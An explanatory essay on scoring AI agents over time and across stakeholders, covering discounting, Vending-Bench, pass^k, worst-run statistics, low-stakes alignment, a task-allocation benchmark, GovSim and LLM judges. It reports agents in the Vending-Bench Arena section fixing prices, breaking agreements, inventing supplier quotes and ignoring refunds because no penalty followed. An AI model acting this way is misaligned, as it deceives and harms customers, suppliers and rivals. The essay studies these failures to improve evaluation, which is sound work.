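An assistant could accept inconsistency and reset Petra's and Ivan's weights to be equal at every step. How much harm this does depends on the decision. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two hotel owners with discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. Each earns $3 million a year. If they expand the hotel, each pays $1 million once and earns $6 million in every later year. The table gives the discounted value of each plan in millions of dollars.

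| Years before expanding | Patient owner | Impatient owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 4.2 | **14.1** |
| 3 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 14 |
| Never | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The best plan is to wait two years and then expand. But a manager who recalculated every year with equal weights would always decide to wait another two years and would never expand. The total would fall only to 13.5, and the impatient owner would get their favorite outcome.

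The loss is larger in an example from Pitis, where one person balances work against play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a factor of 0.9. Working every day has a total value of 3.00, but playing for one day and then working forever has the highest total, 3.20. If the person repeats this calculation every morning, they play every day, for a total of only 1.00. With the adjusted weights, they would start work on the second day.

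### What consistency costs

The adjusted weights keep the plan in place by steadily reducing Ivan's influence. Petra's weight relative to Ivan's grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step, so after five steps it is about 19 times its starting value. Bahmani and colleagues prove that, after a limited number of steps, the best plan follows the most patient person's preferences and uses the others' only to break ties.

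How soon this happens depends on each person's starting weight. If both start with the same weight, Petra has an advantage, because her discount weights add up to 10 over an endless future and Ivan's add up to only 2. Dividing each person's score by the sum of their discount weights removes this advantage, and Ivan then starts with five times Petra's weight.

| Steps since the start | Petra's share of the weight, equal start | Petra's share, scores divided by the sum of weights |
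|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 2 | 76% | 39% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 98.6% |

If the assistant divided a fixed supply of goods at every step, and each person's satisfaction rose with the logarithm of their share, these percentages would also be Petra's share of the goods. Pakhnin describes a more general result that Truman Bewley proved in 1982. If people consume separately, and no change to the plan could benefit one person without harming another, the most patient person eventually consumes everything, even if the others are only slightly less patient.

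Millner and Heal defend the shift in weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune and share it equally. Ada spends her half quickly and Bertha saves. If a planner restored equal weights ten years later, some of Bertha's savings would go to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her share.

This defense works only if the impatient person received something early in return. Suppose Petra and Ivan never disagree during the first five steps. Ivan then gains nothing from his higher early weight, yet Petra's preferences count 19 times as much as his when they first disagree. An assistant that adjusts weights by elapsed time alone treats this case the same as Ada's.

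Restarting the weights is easier to justify when the people change. In another example from Millner and Heal, a country decides in every generation how much oil to extract. They predict that each generation will weigh its living members' views afresh, because earlier and later generations have no vote, but they do not argue that this is fair. Pitis does argue that people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever.

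Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which gradually pulls the weights back to their starting values:

new weight = η × (old weight × own factor / common factor) + (1 − η) × starting weight.

Here η (eta) is between 0 and 1. With η and the common factor both at 0.9 and equal starting weights, Petra's weight stays at 1. Ivan's falls to 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, but never below 0.2, so Petra never counts more than five times as much as Ivan. After two steps, waiting for the 13 is worth 10.2, and the pair still keeps to its plan. But with a common factor of 0.5, Petra's weight would grow without limit. Pitis calls the choice of this factor a normative question and leaves it open.

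### One rate for everyone, or none

A common discount rate is consistent and easy to explain, and it doesn't reduce anyone's influence over time. But choosing the rate can settle the dispute in advance, because the assistant waits for the 13 if the common discount factor is above 10/13 (about 0.77) and takes the 10 if it is below. The assistant may also reject changes that everyone wants, as the three-step example showed.

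Adding up the scores without discounting is the same as using a common factor of 1. The assistant then always waits for the 13. It would also wait for 10.5 rather than take 10 now, although the 10.5 is worth only 9.45 to Petra and 5.25 to Ivan. Whether the assistant should overrule both of them depends on the general arguments about discounting and on why they are impatient. If Ivan has a bill to pay today and cannot borrow, for example, a later benefit really is worth less to him.

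For a fixed group with a clear starting date, the adjusted weights have the strongest case, provided the impatient members benefit early. If they don't, historical discounting gives them some protection.

### Scoring a finished record

An evaluator who scores a record after the event isn't following a plan that they might later abandon. They can therefore add up individually discounted scores with constant weights and remain consistent, as long as they discount every score from the same starting date. Millner and Heal show that this method is equivalent to adjusting the weights as time passes.

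The ranking can still change if the evaluator moves the starting date. Suppose one assistant took 10 at step 2 and another waited and got 13 at step 3. Counting from step 0, the second assistant scores higher, by 5.55 to 5.3. If the evaluator counts from step 2 instead and gives Petra and Ivan equal weights, the first assistant scores higher, by 10 to 9.1. Changing the weights at step 2 to 0.76 for Petra and 0.24 for Ivan would restore the original ranking.

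The evaluator also doesn't have to use the discount factors that people reveal when they plan. Under Ivan's factor, a bad experience five steps after the start has about 3% of the weight of an equally bad one at the start. But Millner and Heal point out that choices about the future can't reveal whether past experiences still matter to a person's welfare. Looking back, Ivan may think the two bad experiences mattered equally. An undiscounted average would reflect that view, and it wouldn't make any assistant break a promise, because the decisions have already been made.

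This freedom disappears if developers use the scores to train the next assistant. If they restart the count with equal weights at every review, they reward the assistant for taking the 10 at step 2, even though the same method scored waiting higher at step 0.

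## AI agents that run a simulated shop for a year

An evaluator who scores a finished record must also decide what to include in it. In Vending-Bench, a test from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine for months and is scored only on the money the business has earned by the end.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day. The agent looked for suppliers with a search engine, ordered goods by email, set prices, and told a helper program when to restock the vending machine and collect the cash. A language model wrote the suppliers' replies. A formula set each day's sales from the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Each task was simple, but doing them all sensibly for months was hard. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent could not pay the daily fee ten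 days in a row. The score was net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year. It adds adversarial suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The headline score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,181.87. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a person with a strong strategy could earn.

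Fixed rules can also outperform current models at long business tasks. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, 2026) started agents with $1 million. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than that, and every model did worse than a simple rule-based program.

The scores from the two versions of Vending-Bench are not comparable. Runs in the first version had different lengths, so an agent that used fewer messages per day had more days to make money. Unsold stock also made up much of the score in that version. Of the ten runs by the two best models, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, so at least nine would have shown no profit under the second version's rules.

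### A year and five runs in one number

The headline score combines the days of a year into one closing balance, then averages the balances from five runs. The closing balance doesn't show when an agent earned its money. Suppose two agents each start with $500. One earns $2,500 every quarter, and the other earns $5,000 in each of the first two quarters and nothing afterwards. Both close the year with $10,500. The average doesn't show how much the runs differed. An agent that closes with $13,000 in four runs and $500 in the fifth also averages $10,500.

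An evaluator looking for bad months has to check each run before averaging them. Suppose each of five runs earns $1,000 a month except for one month with no income, and that month is different in each run. The average across runs never falls below $800 a month, which hides the months with no income, just as averaging hid individual patients' outcomes in the clinical trial.

The 2025 paper reported the average result, the worst run, and how far into a run the agent stopped selling anything. The models are now old, but the figures show how much these summaries can differ.

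| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Sonnet's average was more than twice the human's result, but at least two of its five runs ended below the human's, and in one run it sold nothing.

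Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash have the same worst-run score, $476, though Gemini 1.5 Flash failed within days in four runs out of five. That score is the starting $500 minus twelve daily fees of $2. An agent that does nothing loses only the daily fee, so the worst-run score partly measures how many days a failed agent kept paying it. A model that stopped early could score higher than one that kept trying for months and lost money.

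### The July 2026 competition

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Each is told to make more money than the others. According to TechFeed, in a round on July 24, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, while Claude Opus 5 had about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 about $3,200. The agents knew that their competitors were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

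The trade reports *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) and *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) give $11,182 as Opus 5's average in this competition. The figure almost certainly comes from the solo test. It matches the solo average to the dollar, and TechRepublic also reports that Sol won the competition, which would be odd if Opus 5 had finished thousands of dollars ahead.

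The agents soon began to fix prices. Vending Times describes Sol proposing a minimum price and then selling below it. TechRepublic, citing Andon Labs' post, reports that Opus 5 broke 11 such agreements across all the runs, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus 5 also invented quotes from competing suppliers to get lower prices. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but it later made similar proposals, including one to divide the products among the machines.

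Customers with faulty goods also did badly. Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. The agents could write to management, but every message got the same automatic reply: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon."

The final balance does not show how much money an agent earned by choosing popular products and how much it kept by ignoring refunds. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) says that Andon Labs had not designed the test to find such misconduct. The company took notice when Claude Opus 4.6 began to behave this way, and then started to study how agents made their money as well as how much they made.

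### What the other parties would have scored

In Klassen and colleagues' terms, Vending-Bench is an end-only evaluation with one stakeholder, the owner. Customers, suppliers and rival shops don't count as stakeholders. The published figures on harm to them are totals over whole runs, so they don't show when the harm happened or whether it was getting worse.

A hypothetical example shows what a monthly record could add. In month 1, an agent and its rival each sell 400 cans from their machines at $2, and each can costs them $1. In month 2 they agree to charge $2.50, and each sells 300. In month 3 the agent secretly cuts its price to $2.25 and sells 500 cans, while the rival sells only 120. In month 4 both return to $2 and sell 400 cans each, but the agent ignores $100 of refund requests and uses a made-up quote to buy its 400 cans for 10 cents less each. The table shows each party's gain or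 loss compared with month 1.

| | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's owner | +$50 | +$225 | +$40 | +$315 |
| Rival | +$50 | −$220 | $0 | −$170 |
| Customers | −$300 | −$185 | −$100 | −$585 |
| Supplier (from the false quote) | $0 | $0 | −$40 | −$40 |

The closing balance records only the owner's $315. Customers lose the most in month 2, when both shops are doing well and keeping their price-fixing agreement. They lose less in month 3, after the agent breaks it. Breaking such an agreement usually lowers prices, so the number of broken agreements is a poor measure of harm to customers. It is a better measure of whether other businesses can trust the agent, but an evaluator would also need to know how many agreements each agent made, since an agent that makes none can't break any.

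The table omits people who stopped buying because of the higher price, so it understates the customers' loss. It also doesn't specify how to weigh a dollar lost by a customer against one gained by the owner. Adding the four totals gives −$480. A designer who cared most about the worst-treated party would look at the customers' row first.

Better conduct does not have to lower the balance. Sol paid far more in refunds than Opus 5 and still won. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and made less money, but it may have earned less because it was worse at business. Petersson connects the drop to Anthropic's removal of a part of training that was meant to teach business skills. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to deceptive negotiation, yet Fable 5 also scored below the older Opus 4.7.

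Scores from simulations may also be a poor guide to how an agent would treat real customers. In a case Petersson describes, Fable considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. The same model might refund a real person, or it might treat that person as simulated too.

### Success on every attempt

A common way to measure an agent's reliability is to repeat a task and check how often the agent succeeds every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced a measure of this, pass^k, in *τ-bench* (2024), which tests agents on requests from simulated airline and retail customers. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

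If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. For example, if success in the old Vending-Bench runs means finishing with a higher net worth than at the start, Sonnet succeeded in three of five runs and o3-mini in four.

| | Average net worth | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
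|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| o3-mini | $907 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Sonnet's successes were much larger, so someone who could run the shop once and afford to lose the $500 would prefer it, but someone who needed three shops to stay profitable would prefer o3-mini. Five runs are too few to choose confidently, since one different result would change every percentage in its row.

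A high pass^k means that an agent is consistent, which is not always good for the people it serves. Suppose two agents each handle 80% of refund requests correctly. The first has a 20% chance of failing on any request, while the second always fails on the same fifth of requests, perhaps those written in another language. The first agent's pass^8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%, and the second's is 80%. Yet some of the second agent's customers can never get a refund, whereas almost all of the first agent's customers succeed by their third attempt. Pass^k suits a business that wants to know which tasks it can safely hand over, but an evaluator concerned about the worst-served customers also needs success rates for each kind of customer.

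### Decline within a long run

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance of no error in 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90% for 100 steps but only 5% for 3,000, the length of a short run of Vending-Bench 2. Even a very accurate agent will therefore make mistakes during the year, and its profit depends on how well it recovers.

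Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and measured how AI agents' success rates on the same tasks fell as the tasks got longer. Toby Ord's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) argues that the results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute of the task. If so, the tasks an agent can complete dependably are much shorter than those it completes half the time. An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 3.2 hours, and would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than nine minutes.

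This comparison uses separate tasks of different lengths. Vending-Bench follows one agent through a single long task, and there the errors were far from independent. Many failures in the 2025 runs began when the agent tried to restock the machine on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, although the goods would arrive only later that day. A person would have waited or checked the stock again. In one run, Sonnet instead declared the business closed, and when the simulation kept charging $2 a day, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. An o3-mini agent began typing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

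Backlund and Petersson conclude that running out of memory cannot be the only cause of the agents' failures. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history, although they could also save notes. Sonnet's memory filled up after 51 days on average, but its sales continued for another 51 days. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could see 10,000.

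Recovery matters as much as the error rate. Suppose a shop that is working has a 1% chance of breaking down at each step, and a shop that has broken down has a chance r of recovering at each step. In the long run, the share of time that it works is

r / (r + 0.01).

If r is 50%, the shop works 98% of the time. If r is 1%, it works half the time, and if r is zero, it eventually stops for good. The chance of 100 steps without a breakdown is 37% in all three cases. Some of the old agents recovered after a long time. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up after about 245 messages and mostly complained for hundreds more. It then noticed that an email about a delivery had arrived after its failed attempt to restock, tried restocking again and made some sales.

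The closing balance reflects some of the cost of such a gap but not its length. Weekly sales figures would show the gap directly, and their average over the last few weeks would show whether the agent was still working when the test ended. Recency weighting is clearly useful here because the question is whether to leave the agent in charge of the shop.

### More runs make the worst one look worse

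Reporting the worst run makes occasional disasters visible, but it is misleading when agents have had different numbers of runs. In the 2025 study, the human played only once, so the lowest human result was also the average, while each model generally had five runs and so more chances of a bad result. Backlund and Petersson point this out, although they expect people would vary much less. Their participant thought going bankrupt would be very unlikely however many times they played.

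The size of the effect is known if the results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The expected lowest result is then a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean. The standard deviation measures how spread out the results are. The last column uses an invented agent with a mean of $11,000 and a standard deviation of $3,000.

| Number of runs | Expected lowest result, in standard deviations below the mean | Example |
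|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $11,000 |
| 5 | 1.16 | $7,500 |
| 12 | 1.63 | $6,100 |
| 50 | 2.25 | $4,250 |

The agent is the same in every row. With 5 runs, the chance that at least one falls in the worst tenth of the agent's possible results is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 50 runs, it is over 99%. A developer who runs an agent more times therefore tends to report a lower minimum than a competitor who runs the same agent fewer times.

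The worst period in a year also tends to look worse when the periods are shorter. Scoring by week gives 52 chances of a bad period, compared with 12 when scoring by month. Weekly results also vary more in proportion to their size, because good and bad weeks within a month partly cancel out. A worst-period score means little unless the evaluator fixes the length and number of periods in advance.

If one agent has 50 runs and another has 5, the evaluator can make the comparison fair by taking every possible set of five from the 50 and averaging the lowest result from each set. Another option is to report the level that 90% of runs exceed, which, unlike the lowest result, does not tend to fall as runs are added. But this measure needs far more than five runs to be accurate, and it ignores how bad the remaining 10% are, which an average of the worst tenth of runs would take into account.

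A company that opens 50 real shops run by the agent in the table should expect the worst one to do much worse than the worst of five, and that difference is a real loss. Correcting the minimum for sample size is useful for comparing agents, but a company deciding how much money to hold in reserve needs the uncorrected minimum for 50 shops.

Rare misconduct is also hard to rule out with a few runs. Andon Labs has begun to copy the records of its real businesses and let AI agents continue from the same point in simulation, so it can repeat one decision many times. In one case, a listener asked an AI-run radio station for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. Petersson reports that Grok 4.3 played it in over 90% of 25 trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. A model with an 11% chance of playing the song each time would have about a 5% chance of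 refusing 25 times in a row. So 25 refusals make a high rate of misconduct unlikely, but they are only weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

### When an average is enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a condition under which average performance is what matters. In *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about how the system behaves over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. No single decision can then do much damage, and people can correct a repeated error before the damage adds up.

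When no single decision can cause a large loss, developers can keep checking a sample of the system's decisions and retraining it on the results. The system will still make mistakes in new situations, but only until the next correction. Suppose a shop agent makes 5,000 decisions in a year and handles four new situations badly. If each bad decision costs at most $5 and the owner corrects each problem within 30 decisions, the total loss is at most 4 × 30 × $5 = $600, or 12 cents per decision. An average describes this shop well, but it would be misleading if one decision lost $50,000 and bankrupted the owner, because that loss spread over 5,000 decisions is only $10 per decision.

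Many of the decisions in running a vending machine meet the condition. A badly chosen snack or a week of overpricing costs a few dollars, and the owner can correct the mistake. Even a real café can be low-stakes for a company that can replace its manager. Petersson says that Andon Labs' café in Stockholm lost 6,000 (in an unstated currency) over a few months under Gemini, which at one point agreed to a 99% discount. Somebody was watching the accounts and could act on the losses, and the company then gave the job to GPT.

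The July competition had no such correction. Customers could complain and agents could report each other, but nobody responded, so a practice like ignoring refunds could continue all year. Each refund was small, and a real company could have repaid the customers later if it had recorded their complaints. Low stakes make it safe to average over decisions, but they do not ensure that the average measures the right thing. A developer who retrained an agent on its closing balance would reward it for ignoring refunds, and the agent would only learn this faster if it were retrained more often.

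Some plans in these simulations would become harder to reverse over time. According to Andon Labs, Fable 5 reasoned about turning a competitor into a dependent customer whose supplies it would control. The rival could still buy elsewhere after the first wholesale order, but after a year it might have lost its other suppliers. A reviewer who saw only yearly averages would find out too late to prevent this. In other business simulations, the same model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

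Decisions that are minor for one shop can also be serious when thousands of shops use the same model. If the shops all raised prices together, customers would have nowhere cheaper to go, even though each shop's record would show only a small change. An evaluator who wants to rely on averages therefore has to consider all the copies together and check how quickly someone could stop them.

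## A language model that shares out work among many recipients

The Social Welfare Function benchmark, released in October 2025, scores both how productive a group is and how evenly a model treats its members, whereas Vending-Bench scores an agent on what one owner earns. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) cast a language model as the mayor of a small town who assigns tasks to 12 residents, which are smaller language models of very different ability. A resident earns a commission for each task received, even if they fail it, so the benchmark measures a resident's welfare by the number of tasks they receive.

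Each of the 63 cases has 50 tasks, a mixture of factual questions and mathematics problems. If a resident fails a task, the mayor can give it to someone else, so a case takes about 100 assignments. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same residents tend to do well throughout a case. The mayor therefore can't avoid the conflict between productivity and equality by waiting for tasks that suit the weaker residents.

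### The Gini coefficient and the score

The vaccine example used the Gini coefficient to measure inequality between two countries. For n recipients with totals x₁ to xₙ and mean m, the general formula is

Gini = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2n²m).

The sum includes each pair twice, once in each direction. If three recipients have 2, 1 and 1 tasks, the sum is 4 and the Gini is 4 / 24, or 0.17. The Gini is 0 if everyone receives the same amount. If k of n recipients share all the work equally and the rest get none, it is 1 − k/n. With 12 residents, it is 0.5 when six share the work equally and 0.92 when one does all of it.

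Productivity here means return on investment, the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing all the answers. The cost depends on the length of each answer and the speed of the model that wrote it. The benchmark combines the two measures by multiplication:

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment.

Halving either factor halves the score. Giving all the work to three residents instead of 12 cuts the first factor to a quarter, so the score rises only if returns more than quadruple.

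### Simple rules against language models

Shi and colleagues tested 20 models, which were leading ones in 2025, and several simple rules. The table shows a selection.

| Who assigns the tasks | 1 − Gini | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| Rule: residents with the highest returns so far | 0.25 | **122.2** | 31.2 |
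| DeepSeek-V3 (best model) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (13th) | 0.53 | 48.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort (20th) | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models. But another simple rule, which chose among the six residents with the best returns, scored 17.0, below every model.

The order of the top two rules depends on how the score combines the measures. If it used the square root of 1 − Gini, so that equality mattered less, the rule aimed at high returns would rank first by a wide margin. GPT-5 ranks below DeepSeek-V3 however the measures are combined, because it did worse on both.

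The ranking also differed greatly from that of Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for first place. Shi and colleagues suggest that some of the strongest chatbots trusted first impressions too much. At the start of each case, the mayor sees the residents' results on general tests. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each resident correlated at 0.88 with those results but only 0.26 with the returns the resident later achieved. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 0.56 and 0.76. These correlations use totals for whole cases, so they don't show whether a model corrected its first impressions during a case.

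### Threats, rewards and short answers

The standard instructions already ask the mayor to be fair and efficient. The researchers gave ten of the models an extra sentence or two about fairness and measured the average change.

| Extra instruction | 1 − Gini | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unfair mayor risks dismissal | +0.08 | −6.3 | +1.5 |
| Fairness can strengthen the mayor's position | +0.08 | −7.3 | +1.4 |
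| Two moral appeals, tested separately | +0.02 to +0.03 | −1.0 to −2.7 | +0.5 to +0.6 |

The averages don't show how much the models differed. The threat of dismissal raised Claude Sonnet 4's equality measure by 0.23 and its score by 3.1. The promise of a stronger position raised the equality measure of Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS by 0.17, but its returns fell so much that its score dropped slightly.

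Limiting how much a model could write before choosing had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in one short sentence, its equality measure fell from 0.59 to 0.45. A change in the instructions partway through a long deployment could therefore change who gets the work, even if nobody intended it.

### The order of the work

The Gini coefficient in the score covers every assignment since the start of a case, so the order of the assignments does not affect it. Suppose residents A, B and C share 12 equal tasks. The last column of the table shows the highest Gini for any four consecutive tasks.

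| Order | After 4 tasks | After 8 tasks | After 12 tasks | Worst window of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAABBBBCCCC | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| AABBCCAABBCC | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |
| ABCABCABCABC | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |

The benchmark's score uses only the figure after the last task, so all three orders would count as perfectly equal. The mayor sees the running Gini after each assignment, but keeping it low along the way doesn't improve the score. An evaluator with the record of assignments could calculate the other columns without rerunning anything.

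Checking the running Gini more often would help only at first, because it becomes less sensitive as the total grows. With three residents it equals

2 × (highest count − lowest count) / (3 × total).

When one resident is a single task ahead, the Gini coefficient is 0.67 after the first task and 0.02 after the 31st. If each resident has had 20 tasks and the next six all go to A, the running Gini rises only to 0.06, but the Gini over a rolling window of the last six tasks is 0.67. A rolling window also avoids leaving the periods between checkpoints unmonitored.

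The average over all windows shows how common unequal spells are, and the worst window shows how bad they get. For the first order in the table, the average Gini over windows of four is 0.52. But a window has to be long enough for everyone to have a turn. With 12 residents, the Gini over six tasks can't be lower than 0.5, however fair the mayor is.

Short windows can also give a good plan a low score when changing workers takes time. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) describes four agents who share one job for 100 steps, where each handover uses up a step. If one agent keeps the job throughout, it earns 100 and the others earn nothing. Simple turn-taking is fair but earns only 50 in total. The best fair plan earns 96, or 24 each, but requires the agents to work in long stretches. Over any window of ten steps, this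 plan looks almost as unequal as leaving one agent in the job. A suitable window would be close to the full 100 steps, unless the agents can't wait that long for their income.

### Fishing until the lake is empty

The order of assignments in the mayor's town doesn't change how much work there will be, but in GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), taking more now can leave nothing for later. Five AI agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the limit, but if fewer than five tons remain, the lake collapses and the fishing ends. Together the agents can catch 50 tons a month, or ten each, for all 12 months.

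The researchers reported several measures, including the number of months the lake lasted, each agent's total catch, and equality, which they defined as 1 minus the Gini of the total catches. A group that tries to catch slightly too much, such as 60 tons a month, can look better for some time than a sustainable group that catches 50.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
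| Total catch so far, 50 a month | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 600 |
| Total catch so far, 60 a month | 60 | 120 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Fish available to the second group next month | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second group is ahead for three months, and its catch is perfectly equal if its members always catch the same amount. Its monthly catch also shows no sign of the problem in the first two months, so neither a worst-period nor a recency-weighted score would detect it in time, but counting the remaining fish would. When present decisions affect future opportunities, an evaluator needs to record what remains as well as what people have received.

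Discounting can favor the collapse. Emptying the lake in the first month gives each agent 20 tons, while steady fishing gives each 10 tons a month for a year. If each month counts for half as much as the one before, the year of steady fishing is worth slightly less than 20 tons.

Many of the 2024 models emptied the lake in the first month. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku agents, for example, ended with 20 tons each. GPT-4o did best, with an average catch of 66 tons, but the resource lasted the full year in only 53% of its runs. The two models had similar equality scores, 91% for Claude 3 Haiku and 94% for GPT-4o. Reminding agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount made it last four months longer on average.

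Piatti and colleagues argue that no single number can describe the whole state of such a game. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) nevertheless combines the GovSim measures into one score, giving most weight to survival and restraint. This weighting avoids rewarding a high early catch, but the lake's survival doesn't guarantee that everyone who depends on it survives.

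*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested newer models in a version where each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out for good if its catch and savings fall short. When fish were plentiful, at least one agent remained after all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, but only 52.5% of runs lasted that long without any agent dropping out through poverty.

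In another version, agents could pass laws, but the lake shrank until it could not feed all five. Only 2.5% of runs lasted without anyone starving. Giving the agents more time to reason raised this to 27.5%, and so did giving them a shared reserve of 100 units. All 11 groups that succeeded with more reasoning had expelled members, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with the reserve kept everyone. Both changes get the same score because the measure counts starvation as failure but not expulsion.

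### Judges who change the weights

The scores in these simulations come from fixed formulas. For open-ended work, such as planning a holiday for a group, developers often use a language model to judge the result. The model has to estimate how well a plan suits each person and decide how much each person counts.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, tested whether a judge weights people consistently. They prepared 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people, and reworded each plan 55 times without changing the itinerary or how well it met anyone's needs. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated each traveler's satisfaction from 1 to 10 and gave each traveler a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The plan's score was the weighted sum of the ratings. The weights should have stayed the same across rewordings, since the travelers and their requests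 did not change.

The researchers compared the weights for each version with the judge's average weights for that plan and calculated how much the difference changed the score. The table gives this change as a percentage of the standard deviation of scores across rewordings.

| Travelers | Average shift | Shift exceeded in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 9.4% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 37.7% |
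| 8 | 14.4% | 37.9% |

The standard deviation here measures the spread between versions of the same plan, so the figures don't show how often drifting weights would reverse the order of two different plans. With eight travelers, drift accounted for only 5.3% of the variance in scores. Changes in the satisfaction ratings were a larger source of inconsistency.

Drift can still matter in individual cases. In a plan for five people, the judge rated two travelers' satisfaction at 8 and the others' at 6, 2 and 1. The judge's average weights would have given a score of about 4.4. For one rewording, the judge gave more weight to the two least satisfied travelers, and the score fell to 3.7.

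Zheng and colleagues show why the size of the shift depends on inequality. If the weights of n people vary to the same degree and always add up to 1, the variance that drift adds to the score is

n² / (n − 1) × variance of each weight × variance of satisfaction across people.

If everyone is equally satisfied, changing the weights has no effect. Drift in the weights is most damaging when a plan serves some people well and others badly, which is also when an evaluator most needs a reliable score.

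Changing weights make it hard to compare periods, because the score can move without any change in how well the system serves people. Suppose two people rate a system 9 and 1 in January, and the judge weights them equally. The score is 5. In February their ratings fall to 8.9 and 0.9, but the judge raises the first person's weight from 0.5 to 0.55. The score rises to 5.3, although both people are worse off. This 10% increase in a weight is about the typical variation that Zheng and colleagues measured with eight travelers.

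Averaging over many periods reduces this problem if the drift is random. Recency weighting helps less because it relies on fewer periods. In a long record with γ at one half, a recency-weighted score is about as noisy as a plain average of three periods. A worst-period score may simply pick out the month in which the judge gave the least satisfied people the most weight. If developers replace the judge halfway through the year, even a long average can't make the two halves comparable.

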